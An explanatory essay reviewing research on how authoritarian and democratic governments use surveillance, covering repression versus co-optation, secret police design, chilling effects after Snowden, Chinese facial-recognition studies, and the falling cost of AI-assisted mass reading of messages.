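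In this model the ruler and the opposition always have the same information. If surveillance gave a ruler a reliable secret report on his popularity, the moderately repressive ruler could leave his forces in barracks when he was popular and mobilise them only when he was not. His expected payoff would rise from 0.57 to about 0.74. The heavily repressive ruler would gain less, from 0.8 to about 0.89, because ignorance only led him to mobilise unnecessarily some of the time.

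Gehlbach and colleagues also consider a partly rigged election as a remedy. The moderately repressive ruler does best with an election that he always wins if he is popular and wins by fraud a third of the time if he is not. This is little enough fraud for the opposition to accept a victory as good evidence of his popularity, and his chance of survival rises to about 71%. In the other 29% of cases he loses the election and falls, a risk that a ruler who relies on a secret report does not run. Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland both had to step down after votes that went against them.

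### Buying off moderates or arresting radicals

A ruler who knows he is unpopular still does not know whom to arrest. Xu's theory of how rulers respond to this problem applies to stable dictatorships that cannot rely on revenue from oil or other natural resources, and that want to prevent mass protest rather than suppress it with violence.

An authoritarian ruler can keep control through repression or co-optation, which means buying support or acquiescence with benefits such as welfare, jobs or public services. He can aim either at particular people or at everyone. Repressing everyone damages the economy, invites foreign sanctions and may provoke the uprising he fears. Bribing individual radicals is expensive, because the people who hate the government most will ask the highest price. It is also unreliable, because the radical can take the money and protest anyway, and the ruler can stop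 paying once the danger has passed. That leaves targeted repression, which is coercion aimed at identified individuals, and benefits for everyone, such as clinics and pensions.

Officials can build a clinic in a restless district knowing only that the district is restless, but they need names to arrest the organisers of the unrest.

A large protest usually needs some radicals to start it and many moderates to join. The ruler can prevent it by removing the radicals or by keeping the moderates content enough to stay at home. If he cannot tell radicals from moderates, he pays for public services, which will not win over the radicals but may leave them without followers. Once surveillance lets him find the radicals, arresting them costs less than keeping everyone else happy, so he spends less on public services.

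The following numbers are purely illustrative. There are 20 radicals, and public goods that would keep the moderates at home cost 1,000. An arrest costs 5, and each radical whom the police fail to detect costs the regime 100 in unrest. If the police detect a share *d* of the radicals, relying on repression costs

20 × [5*d* + 100(1 − *d*)] = 20(100 − 95*d*).

| Share of radicals detected | Cost of repression | Cost of public goods | Cheaper choice |
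|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 1,000 | Public goods |
| 25% | 1,525 | 1,000 | Public goods |
| 50% | 1,050 | 1,000 | Public goods |
| 60% | 860 | 1,000 | Repression |
| 75% | 575 | 1,000 | Repression |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | Repression |

The two costs are equal when *d* is 50/95, or about 0.53. So a fairly small improvement in surveillance, from 50% to 60%, is enough to make the ruler withdraw public goods that cost him 1,000. The moderates lose these goods even though they have done nothing, and even if the police have learned nothing about them, because they had been getting clinics only while the police could not pick out their neighbours.

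The threshold also depends on the price of the goods. If a recession raises that price to 1,500, repression becomes the cheaper choice once the police can detect about 26% of the radicals. Xu suggests that an economic downturn or a war may push dictators towards surveillance because they can no longer afford to be generous.

The example makes repression look too easy in at least two ways. First, it fixes the number of radicals, but people who lose their clinic may become radicals themselves. If withdrawing the goods turned 30 moderates into radicals, there would be 50 to deal with, and repression would not be cheaper until the police could detect about 84% of them. Second, it assumes that the police never arrest the wrong person. Suppose they detect 75% of the original 20 radicals but also arrest 60 harmless people. At 5 per arrest, the mistakes add 300 and bring the cost of repression to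 875, which is still less than the cost of public goods. If each mistaken arrest also causes resentment that costs the regime another 10, the total rises to 1,475, and the ruler would have done better to keep the clinics open. So a careless police force is compatible with Xu's theory as long as its victims and their families are too weak or too frightened to retaliate.

Some scholars had expected better information to make dictators more responsive, since a ruler who knows what people want can give it to them. That may happen when the ruler loses little by making concessions. Xu argues that the ruler will usually prefer arrests, and his evidence from Chinese counties fits this. He also acknowledges that arrests may eventually teach people to hide their views more carefully, making the information problem worse. This gives the ruler a reason to keep most repression quiet and publicise only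 a few cases as a deterrent.

Phones and social media also help a regime's opponents find one another. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) models a technology that makes it easier both to organise dissent and to stop people from organising it. When the opposition works harder, the government gains more from preventing dissent, so it does more to prevent it. The opposition then expects to be stopped before it can mobilise, so it does less. In the model, better technology therefore leads to more repression and makes the government more likely to stop the opposition before it mobilises.

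This depends on the government acting before a protest starts, which is the period the model describes. A government that has failed to prevent a protest is in a different position. Feldstein names Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia as places where online protest movements prevailed, although he thinks the overall trend favours governments. Dragu and Lupu also find that a government would never allow a technology that only helped its opponents to organise; it accepts the phone network, for example, because it can listen to calls.

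### Watching the elite and the watchers

A dictator also has to worry about the people around him. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) argues that a ruler needs to know what both his society and his elite are planning before he can punish, reward or persuade anyone. A general planning a coup has good reason to hide it and, unlike a street protester, does not need thousands of people to join him. The police may learn nothing about the general from knowing that the public dislikes the ruler.

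Ordinary officials are less dangerous, but the ruler depends on them for news, and they have reasons to keep bad news from him. In China, county leaders' careers depend partly on keeping order. A local official in Sichuan told Xu in 2015 that when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system automatically alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. But petitioners often want to tell the central government about misconduct by local officials. The surveillance system helps those officials stop them, so it may leave the central government knowing less about its own employees. The central government can make up for some of this by reading complaints about officials on social media, which is one reason to tolerate such complaints.

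The secret police are the hardest people for a ruler to watch, because an agency that knows enough to protect him may also know enough to replace him. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), calls this the coercive dilemma. A ruler who mainly fears a coup tends to create several rival agencies and staff them from a narrow group he trusts, so that no one agency can easily overthrow him. A ruler who mainly fears an uprising does better with a single agency, or one body that coordinates the others, whose officers come from all parts of society. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had at least four security and intelligence agencies and several separate armed forces, with no authority over them all, whereas East Germany had a single agency, the Stasi.

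A ruler who guards against a coup by dividing security work among rival agencies and recruiting officers from a narrow group learns less about his people. Rival agencies have little reason to share what they find, and the officers have few contacts in the neighbourhoods they watch. They therefore struggle to identify opponents before a protest begins, and resort to violence against more people. Greitens contrasts the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, where the agencies remained fragmented and violence grew, with Taiwan, where the security bureau had a coordinating role from 1955 and violence was high in the early years but later fell.

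Syria also had fragmented and socially exclusive security forces. In March 2011 they brutally mistreated several teenagers in Dara'a over fairly mild graffiti, and this mistreatment helped set off a mass uprising. Risa Brooks uses the case in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Greitens's book, to suggest that the design of a police force may help explain why a protest starts as well as how the state responds.

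Differences in manpower may explain part of this pattern. By Greitens's figures, Taiwan had one internal security employee for every 132 people, the Philippines one for every 1,120, and Iraq one for every 5,090. The Stasi had one officer for every 166 East Germans, or one officer or informant for every 67. An agency with that many people would probably know more than Iraq's did, however Saddam had organised it.

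Feaver and colleagues also question how strict the dilemma is. Brooks points out that Hosni Mubarak avoided a coup in Egypt for three decades by striking a bargain with the army, and that some communist governments in Eastern Europe kept unified forces in check by having the party monitor them. Greitens could reply that these rulers had little fear of a coup. But they may have had little to fear because their methods worked, in which case their lack of fear does not explain their choice of police. Joseph Wright adds that almost all of Greitens's cases are dictatorships that became democracies peacefully, unlike most dictatorships since 1945.

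Digital surveillance might make the choice easier. Xu notes that it needs fewer human agents than the Stasi did, which leaves fewer people who might turn on the ruler. It may also let him stop protests early enough that he seldom needs the army, which makes him less dependent on his generals. But somebody still has to run the databases, and a security chief who controls the only complete file on every minister is in a strong position to plan a coup. The ruler could split the data among rival agencies, but then his intelligence would be fragmented again.

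### Democracies spy too

Democracies also conduct large-scale surveillance, as Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, showed by leaking secret American documents in 2013. Schlumberger and colleagues acknowledge that every country can require internet providers to hand over data. Authoritarian governments differ from democracies more in whom they watch, what stops them, and what happens to the people they identify than in whether they use surveillance.

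Xu says that American surveillance focuses mainly on international communications, while authoritarian governments mostly watch their own citizens. The information problem helps explain this difference. In a democracy, peaceful critics have little reason to hide, and a president can look at polls to see how many people oppose her. Foreign spies and terrorists hide from every government, so a democracy has most to learn by watching them. In a dictatorship, peaceful critics also hide, so the ruler has to search for them as well.

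The law also restrains democratic governments more than autocratic ones. After Snowden's disclosures caused a public outcry, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June 2015, which cut back the government's mass collection of phone data. Schlumberger and colleagues argue that in most autocracies the legal process helps keep the ruler in power and nobody can enforce a right to privacy. The limits on autocratic governments are mainly economic and political. Feldstein gives the example of Thailand, whose government blocks websites and prosecutes critics but does not shut down the internet, because this would hurt the economy and alienate the middle class.

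People on a government list can lose income or work even if nobody goes to prison. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had signed a petition to remove him from office, and distributed their names throughout the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Xu cites research which found that these voters' earnings then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Voters in a secure democracy can usually sign such a petition without expecting this. But Venezuela still held multiparty elections at the time, so the case also suggests that an elected government can begin to treat its opponents this way before it abolishes elections.

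The contrast is weaker still for people whom a democratic government regards as a threat. Elected governments bugged Martin Luther King, through the FBI, and carried out the wartime internments in North America. A democracy's restraint at home may also do little to protect people abroad. Facebook granted more than 85 requests for user data from authoritarian governments in the first half of 2019, according to Schlumberger and colleagues, and Western companies have sold such governments software to analyse the data they collect.

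Legal limits also do little against a programme that hardly anyone knows about. Before 2015, the American government collected phone records that included Americans' calls to one another, so describing its surveillance as mainly international omits an important domestic part. Most voters had no chance to object until a contractor leaked documents about the programme.

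## Does surveillance change behaviour and keep regimes in power?

Snowden's leaks in June 2013 made millions of people aware of American surveillance without expanding it. Researchers could therefore test Foucault's claim that people control themselves when they think someone may be watching. If he was right, people should have become more careful that month.

### Wikipedia after Snowden

Jon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), looked for signs of this in Wikipedia traffic. He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism-related words the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, on subjects such as dirty bombs, suicide attacks and eco-terrorism. Readers opened these articles about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Anyone who stopped reading them for fear of the government was giving up a legal activity.

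Penney used a method called an interrupted time series. He fitted one straight line to the monthly views before the leaks and another to the views afterwards, using the equation

views = *a* + *b*·(month) + *c*·(1 after the leaks, 0 before) + *d*·(months since the leaks) + error.

Here *c* is the immediate jump or drop, and *d* is the change in the monthly trend. With all 48 articles included, the drop was about 995,000 views, or more than 30% of the traffic in May. The article on Hamas distorted this result, because it normally got about 72,000 views a month but got 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%. Traffic to the other 47 had been growing by about 41,000 views a month, and after the leaks it shrank by about 26,000 a month.

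Some of the drop was unrelated to terrorism, because traffic to all of English Wikipedia fell by 15% in the same month. Penney also checked articles that people would have less reason to avoid.

| Articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | Just under 25% |
| The 30 of these that people found most sensitive | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies, without two outliers | 19%, not statistically significant |
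| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

The 19% fall for security agencies is uncomfortably close to the 26% fall for terrorism. The 19% fall could have arisen by chance, but so could part of the difference between the two. When Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the difference widened, with falls of 25% for terrorism and 7% for security agencies. A chilling effect of around ten percentage points, on top of the general fall, therefore seems plausible, but its size depends on the method of calculation. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have sent people to articles about terrorism that spring, in which case some of the drop in June was their interest wearing off.

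The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost, pointed out that the article view counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. An article could therefore lose desktop views every month without losing readers. Penney contrasted the decline with the continued growth of Wikipedia as a whole, but he describes that total as covering all platforms, so it would include readers who had moved to phones.

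Even on Penney's figures, most people went on reading. He asked 415 internet users to rate, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62, slightly on the unlikely side. An earlier study by Marthews and Tucker, which Penney took as his model, found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the leaks. These changes are fairly small, but few people in a democracy expect to be arrested for looking something up.

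### Informers and algorithms

Chinese students who organise a protest have more to lose. For *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu surveyed 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019 to find out whether it matters who or what is watching them. He used paper questionnaires because students might have censored their answers about online surveillance if the survey had been online.

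The students read about a university that had forced people out of a new dormitory into an old one with bad conditions, and had refused to refund the difference in price. The residents were discussing a petition to the Ministry of Education. The text said that a petition with more signatures was more likely to succeed, but that those who took part could face interrogation and a demerit on their records. Xu then randomly divided the students into three groups. He told one group that the university had informers among the residents, another that it was monitoring them digitally, and the third that it did not know who was taking part.

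The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after learning about the surveillance. The changes below are relative to the students who read that there was none.

| Question | Average | Informers | Digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | Small fall, not significant |
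| Willingness to join the petition (1–4) | 2.3 | Small fall, not significant | −0.28 |
| Share of other students expected to join | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

Digital surveillance discouraged the petition at least as much as informers did, and it damaged the students' trust in one another and their opinion of the university much less. People feel betrayed when they discover that a friend has been reporting on them, but they seldom feel betrayed by digital monitoring. Xu thinks these results help explain why surveillance states have grown so fast in the digital age.

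Both kinds of surveillance most clearly changed what students expected other students to do. Xu's statistical analysis suggests that this change was the main reason they became less willing to join, and that the loss of trust played little part. In the earlier example of ten people who each protest only if enough others do, a ruler can stop the protest by making each person expect a smaller crowd, without having to change anyone's opinion of the government or even frighten everyone.

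However, nobody in the experiment actually signed or refused to sign anything. The text about informers also described them as betraying people for personal gain, so students may have been reacting to the betrayal as well as to being watched by a human. The petition was online, where a roommate would have had trouble seeing who had signed, which may be why informers did less to deter it. Xu randomly assigned the kinds of surveillance but could not do the same for students' expectations of each other, so his explanation of why they became less willing rests on more assumptions than his finding that they did.

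He also looked for similar effects outside the experiment. On 12 August 2015, explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and online surveillance and censorship in China increased tenfold immediately afterwards. A national survey of nearly 11,000 people was under way at the time. Those who answered after the explosions were less confident that they could speak freely or petition the government than those who answered before, but they trusted other people just as much. The fall in confidence was larger in provinces with more surveillance capacity. This fits the experiment, though the disaster may also have affected answers in ways unrelated to surveillance. For example, approval of the regime also fell, which Xu attributes to the accident itself.

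### Getting used to being watched

Both of these studies measure how people react to news about surveillance. People who live with surveillance for years may react differently. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026), Chen and Zhan used their own fieldwork and two surveillance pilot projects in China that happened to coincide with two national surveys. New surveillance made people considerably more compliant with everyday rules at first, but the effect diminished over time, even when surveillance was reinforced.

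Their explanation is that people get used to the surveillance and revise their estimate of the risk of breaking the rules. A calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that the new cameras work properly. If they do, they get 30% of rule-breakers punished, and if not, they get nobody punished. He therefore puts his own risk at 15%. With the gain of 100 and penalty of 1,000 used earlier, he obeys, because he would break the rule only if the risk were below 10%. Then he sees five neighbours break it without any consequences. If the cameras worked, the chance of this would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. His belief that they work falls to

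0.17 / (0.17 + 1) ≈ 14%,

and his estimate of the risk falls to about 4%. He now breaks the rule, although nobody has switched off a camera.

A government can prevent this by punishing people, but that takes officers as well as cameras. The bluff that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe should therefore work best when a system is new. Dissidents are not necessarily safer once it wears off, because someone who has stopped thinking about the cameras is easier to follow than someone who avoids them, and the police can keep the recordings until they need them.

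*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), also by Chen and Zhan, examines whether people approve of being watched. More than 2,000 Chinese internet users read about the benefits of surveillance, and some also read that the state used it to monitor the whole population, to repress dissidents, or both. Those who read about these purposes supported surveillance less, especially the more intrusive methods. Most respondents accepted cameras in public places and residential areas, but support was far lower for monitoring what people do on their phones.

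Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) got a similar result with China's social credit system, which rates the trustworthiness of people and companies. Telling students about its potential for repression significantly reduced their support, but telling them that it maintained social order did not increase it. *Knowing is disturbing*, which combines a survey experiment with 50 interviews in China, found that learning about digital control greatly reduced people's positive feelings but made them only slightly more upset.

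So a government that publicises its surveillance to deter people is likely to lose some of their support. It may decide that the deterrence is worth the loss. The "resistance" in these studies means disapproving answers in a survey, and Xu's students were less willing to act against the authorities when they knew someone was watching.

### More cameras, more arrests

Rulers care more about whether surveillance helps them control their opponents than about how the average citizen feels. The best evidence comes from the Golden Shield Project, which China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase linked population databases and internet monitoring to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. The second added street cameras. The authorities installed the system in some counties before others, so Xu could compare counties with and without it.

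He used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a county that completed the system increased its police spending from 100 to 140, while a county without the system went from 90 to 120. The increases are 40 and 30, so the estimated effect of the system is 10. Comparing increases removes the influence of permanent differences between the counties and of anything that affects both equally, such as inflation. The estimate still relies on the assumption that both counties would have had the same increase without the system.

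Xu had spending records for about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above the county, had completed the first phase by 2005, while some 280 had not. After 2005, counties in the first group spent 11.6% more on public security than they would have if their spending had moved in parallel with the other counties' spending. Xu also compared counties that had spent similar amounts the year before, in case local governments that were growing keener on repression had built the system sooner, and this gave 3.6%. He treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. A different method, which weights the other counties so that their earlier spending matches, gave 6.9%. The central government paid for most of the system itself, and the local budgets did not include it, so the extra money went on the police, prosecutors and courts.

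Xu estimates that the average county with the completed system spent about 29 million yuan more on security than it otherwise would have, but 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture, with no clear change in education. Welfare spending in these counties still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. If the extra security money had come out of a fixed budget, the losses should have roughly matched the gain, but they were larger. Xu's theory predicts this pattern, because a ruler who can find his radical opponents has less need to keep the moderates content.

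These spending results cover only two years after the first phase was complete, and local police also fight crime. For the second phase, Xu used records of political detentions from 2006 to 2017. The ministry's trials of street cameras took effect in about 50 counties and districts in 2008, another 130 in 2010, and another 470 in 2012. Before 2012, detentions followed almost the same path in the 2012 group as in counties that never took part. Afterwards, they rose more sharply in the 2012 group.

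The pilots added about 0.1 political prisoners per county per year. Since the average was 0.13, Xu says the number almost doubled. The increase amounts to roughly one more activist detained every ten years in a county of half a million people with cameras, or about 60 more a year across all the pilot areas. The true numbers must be larger, because the records include only cases that human rights groups heard about. Without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, the estimated increase per county is between 0.04 and 0.11 a year, depending on the method.

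Whether a small number of arrests matters depends on who is arrested. About 82% of the cases involved offences such as speech, association and spreading information, all of which people need to do to organise a protest. If these prisoners would otherwise have brought thousands of people into the streets, one arrest per county per decade might be enough to make a difference. Xu's data show that the government arrested more people after it installed cameras, but they don't show that there was less protest where there were more arrests.

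By 2017 the counties with and without pilots were detaining about the same number of people. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that the dissidents had learned to hide. Another possibility is that the other counties had bought cameras by then. The ministry had chosen the pilot areas to demonstrate the technology to the rest of the country, and if other counties adopted it, comparing them with the pilot areas would gradually have become meaningless.

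The evidence for effects on public services is less convincing for the camera pilots than for the first phase. Counties with cameras had 2.4% fewer hospital beds, 4.7% less grain and 10.8% less oil crop than Xu would have expected from comparing them with other counties. There was no clear effect on the number of welfare centres, or of pupils in primary or middle schools. Xu uses harvests as a proxy for local government spending on farming. But cameras mostly went into towns, and a county that is turning farmland into suburbs will produce less grain with or without them. He controls for population and industrial output, but these may not fully account for the loss of farmland.

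### Does facial recognition prevent unrest?

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) investigated whether facial recognition reduces unrest and why local governments buy it. They collected nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. One contract, for a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. It contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

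When unrest in a prefecture rose by about 18 reported events, purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.7 contracts in the next quarter. These are increases of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies, and about 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the increase faded after a quarter or so. Police agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras, which help facial recognition work better, so it is less likely that officials were signing contracts just to look busy.

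Something else, such as a factory closure or a new local leader, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that brings them out, but neither is an obvious reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm chose the combinations of local weather conditions that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. When they used only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But the algorithm divides the data at random, and a typical result over 100 divisions was only 0.24. The weather results therefore support the view that unrest leads to purchases, but the effect is probably closer to the original estimate of 0.20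 than to the larger figures.

The study tests whether facial recognition reduces unrest by comparing how places with different amounts of it respond to the same kind of weather. Simply comparing unrest in places with and without the technology would be misleading, because police buy it where there is trouble, which could make it look as though it caused protests. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a spell of weather that favours protest leads to ten extra incidents in a prefecture with little facial recognition and six in one with a lot. If nothing else explains the difference, the technology has prevented four incidents.

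Beraja and colleagues found that such weather led to less unrest where the police had already built up more facial recognition. Systems bought by banks, hospitals and schools showed no such pattern, so the explanation is probably not that places that buy a lot of technology are calmer in general. A history of unrest did not produce the pattern either, so the explanation does not seem to be that police in troubled places had simply learned to deal with crowds.

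This is good evidence that facial recognition, or something that security agencies acquire along with it, reduces local unrest. It is harder to say how much of the reduction comes from the algorithm itself. Agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and moved towards skilled desk jobs. Technology can also make existing officers work harder. According to a Brown University summary of Zhang's research (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026), rulers can use satellite tracking and automated reports to check whether officers patrol their areas and respond to risks, which reduces shirking and helps prevent protests. If a city buys facial recognition as part of a general tightening of its police force, statistics on contracts and incidents cannot separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the tightening.

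The news reports are also a weakness. The 9,267 events amount to fewer than four a day in a country of 1.4 billion people, so the database must miss most local disputes. Only about a quarter of the events in a typical prefecture were protests. The rest were demands and threats, which could include threats to boycott. Beraja and colleagues defend the data by arguing that censors generally do not target news of local unrest, that the purchasing results are similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event, and that Radio Free Asia's reporting gives similar totals. These arguments reasonably address concerns about official censorship. But police who can break up a gathering in ten minutes may also prevent anyone from reporting it, and the data would then understate how many people were angry enough to turn up.

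Beraja and colleagues also found that repression helps the firms that sell the technology. They looked at firms that won their first security contract from a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years later, such a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. The firms were also about three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers conclude that unrest may lead the government to buy AI, and that these purchases then improve AI, which makes the government more secure. They counted products without measuring their quality, and they acknowledge that most were minor innovations.

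They also say that their results do not mean that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, though they add the word "yet". This caution is justified, because the same party governed every prefecture throughout the period, so none of these Chinese studies compares a regime that fell with one that survived. If protesters avoid a well-watched city and meet in the next one, surveillance will seem to work in the first city, but the government will have gained little. Comparing places may also miss some of what surveillance does for a regime, because publicity about facial recognition may frighten people all over China, including in towns that have none.

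### Why watched people still revolt

By contrast, Hager and Krakowski found that places in communist Poland with more secret police had more protest. Xu cites this as a case in which surveillance by people stirred up hatred of the regime. The finding is compatible with the Chinese results if officers and informers make people angry in a way that cameras do not, since angry people may protest even when they know it is risky. In Xu's experiment, too, informers did more damage to students' opinion of the authorities.

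East Germany relied on informers more than any other communist state. At its peak the Stasi employed over 90,000 people and had nearly 170,000 informers. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch found that having more informers left places with lower trust and lower incomes even after East Germany had ceased to exist. The government that recruited the informers did not have to bear this later harm. Xu's finding that digital surveillance reduced trust by less than half as much suggests that the lasting damage might be smaller today, but a questionnaire that students fill in on one afternoon cannot measure the effects of twenty years of monitoring.

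These informers did not prevent the revolution of 1989. The Stasi knew a lot about individual dissidents, but it could not control the events that made their cause look winnable. The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev would no longer send tanks to rescue its allies, and Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way to the West. In Leipzig, demonstrations began to take place every Monday. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched past security forces who had prepared for a confrontation but did not open fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

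This outcome makes sense if surveillance works mainly by making each person expect that few others will protest, as it seemed to in Xu's experiment. Informers can make a person afraid to ask his neighbours what they think, but he no longer needs to ask once he can see thousands of them in the street. The danger to each person also falls as the crowd grows, because even an agency that can identify 70,000 people has trouble arresting them all. Surveillance is therefore much better at preventing a protest than at stopping one that is already large, unless the government is prepared to use force.

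Iran is a more recent test with modern technology. Women's defiance of the cameras used to enforce head-covering rules is roughly what Chen and Zhan's work would predict, since women could see others going uncovered without being punished. The uprising of January 2026 is weaker evidence about the cameras, because the government had installed them to enforce a dress code, not to predict a revolt. It does show that a state with AI surveillance in its streets can still face a mass uprising. But we have no comparison case, so we cannot say whether the protests would have come sooner or been larger without the cameras.

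Anastasopoulos and Lian's death toll, possibly more than thirty thousand, is very uncertain, because a government that has committed a massacre has strong reasons to obstruct the count. But the difference from Leipzig, where the security forces held their fire, does not depend on the exact number. Neither government's surveillance kept people at home, and the outcome depended largely on whether the security forces were willing to shoot.

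These cases may still make surveillance look less useful to rulers than it is, because the revolutions that secret police failed to prevent are well known. If the Stasi broke up a group in 1975 that would otherwise have started a revolution, hardly anyone would know, and probably not even the Stasi could say whether the group would have succeeded.

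## What does AI change about the cost and reach of surveillance?

The Stasi could open a letter or tap a telephone, but an officer then had to read the letter or listen to the tape. Computers and mobile phones later made it very cheap to collect records about people. Until recently, however, interpreting those records took a lot of human attention.

### Following someone for four cents an hour

In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that, before computers, people's privacy depended mostly on practical obstacles. Following a car for four weeks took a large team, so the police rarely did it. Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the cost of such surveillance in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour and assumed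 that following someone covertly takes five agents, so that one is free to follow whichever way the target turns.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Radio beeper on the car, with two agents driving after it | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker on the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $0.04 | $30 |

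The beeper cut the cost of following someone by only about 60%, because two agents still had to stay within range of the signal. The cost fell much further once no agent had to be on duty. Bankston and Soltani left out the price of equipment and, more importantly, the cost of reviewing the data. A month of locations may show that a man visits the same block of flats every Thursday, but someone still has to find out whom he visits and whether it matters.

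The National Security Agency had this problem on a much larger scale. Ball (2026), who worked on the Guardian's reporting of Snowden's leaks, thinks it was collecting far more than it could analyse. Its director wanted to "collect it all", Ball writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*. When the agency had to justify its mass collection to Congress, the one success it could show was catching an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. It may have kept other successes secret, but it had a strong incentive to mention them.

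### From mass surveillance to mass spying

In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective who puts a woman under surveillance reports where she went, whom she met and what she bought. A detective who spies on her hides a bug in her home and reports what she said. Schneier uses "surveillance" more narrowly than most scholars do. Phones and payment cards made it cheap to put whole populations under this kind of surveillance, because they produce the records automatically, but spying still required someone to listen.

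Software has long been able to search conversations for particular words, but this is crude. A search for "petition" misses people who call it "the letter" and catches people petitioning for a new bus stop. Google once talked about using the contents of people's emails to choose their advertisements and later stopped. Schneier guesses that it stopped because the keyword data was too poor to be useful.

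Large language models (LLMs) handle meaning much better than earlier tools. They can condense an hour-long meeting into a page or sort millions of conversations by topic, and a watcher can run as many copies as it can pay for. Schneier therefore expects an era of "mass spying", which he first predicted in December 2023 in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*. He concedes that the models miss things and make mistakes, as people do. His essay lists what they could do but does not test how well they do it.

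### The price of reading everyone's messages

Suppose a million people each write 5,000 words a day. This is deliberately high, and leaves room for transcripts of some of what they say aloud. Together they produce five billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so reading everything would take

5,000,000,000 / 120,000 ≈ 42,000 people.

That is one reader for every 24 people, whereas even the Stasi had only one officer for every 166.

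AI companies charge by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. Five billion words come to about 6.7 billion tokens. At $2 per million tokens, a model could read them all for about $13,300 a day, or just over a cent per person. If the human readers earned $100 a day each, they would cost $4.2 million a day, over 300 times as much. Bankston and Soltani proposed that American courts should treat a new tracking technique as an invasion of privacy once it costs a tenth as much as the old one. Replacing human readers with a model would meet that test even if the model cost thirty times as much as it does.

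A watcher could pay less than $2. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million input tokens for the full model and $0.05 for the smallest version, which would bring the daily bill down to about $8,300 or $330. A watcher might use the small model to discard shopping lists and birthday wishes, and a more capable model to read the rest.

This sum assumes the watcher already has the messages, which is false if people encrypt them and the watcher can't get into their phones. It also includes only the cost of what the model reads. Companies charge more for what the model writes, but at $10 per million tokens, a 50-word note on every person would add only about $670 a day.

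Giving the model context costs more. It reads each day's messages once and doesn't retain them, so it cannot connect today's remark about a picnic to something people planned last week. Rereading everyone's past 30 days of messages every day would raise the bill from $13,300 to $400,000. Working from summaries would avoid that increase, but the summaries would omit things.

Then someone has to check the results. If the model flags 1% of people each day and an officer spends ten minutes on each, checking takes more than 200 officers. At $100 a day each, they cost more than the reading did. When the watcher is looking for something rare, the officers may spend most of their time on harmless people. So AI removes the need for 42,000 readers, but the watcher still has to obtain the messages, check the model's results and send someone to act.

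### Searching the past

Reading everyone's messages every day may be wasteful. A watcher can store them instead and read a person's messages only if that person attracts its interest. At 5,000 words a day, ten years of one person's messages come to about 18 million words. A human would need 152 working days to read them, while a model would do it for about $49 at $2 per million tokens.

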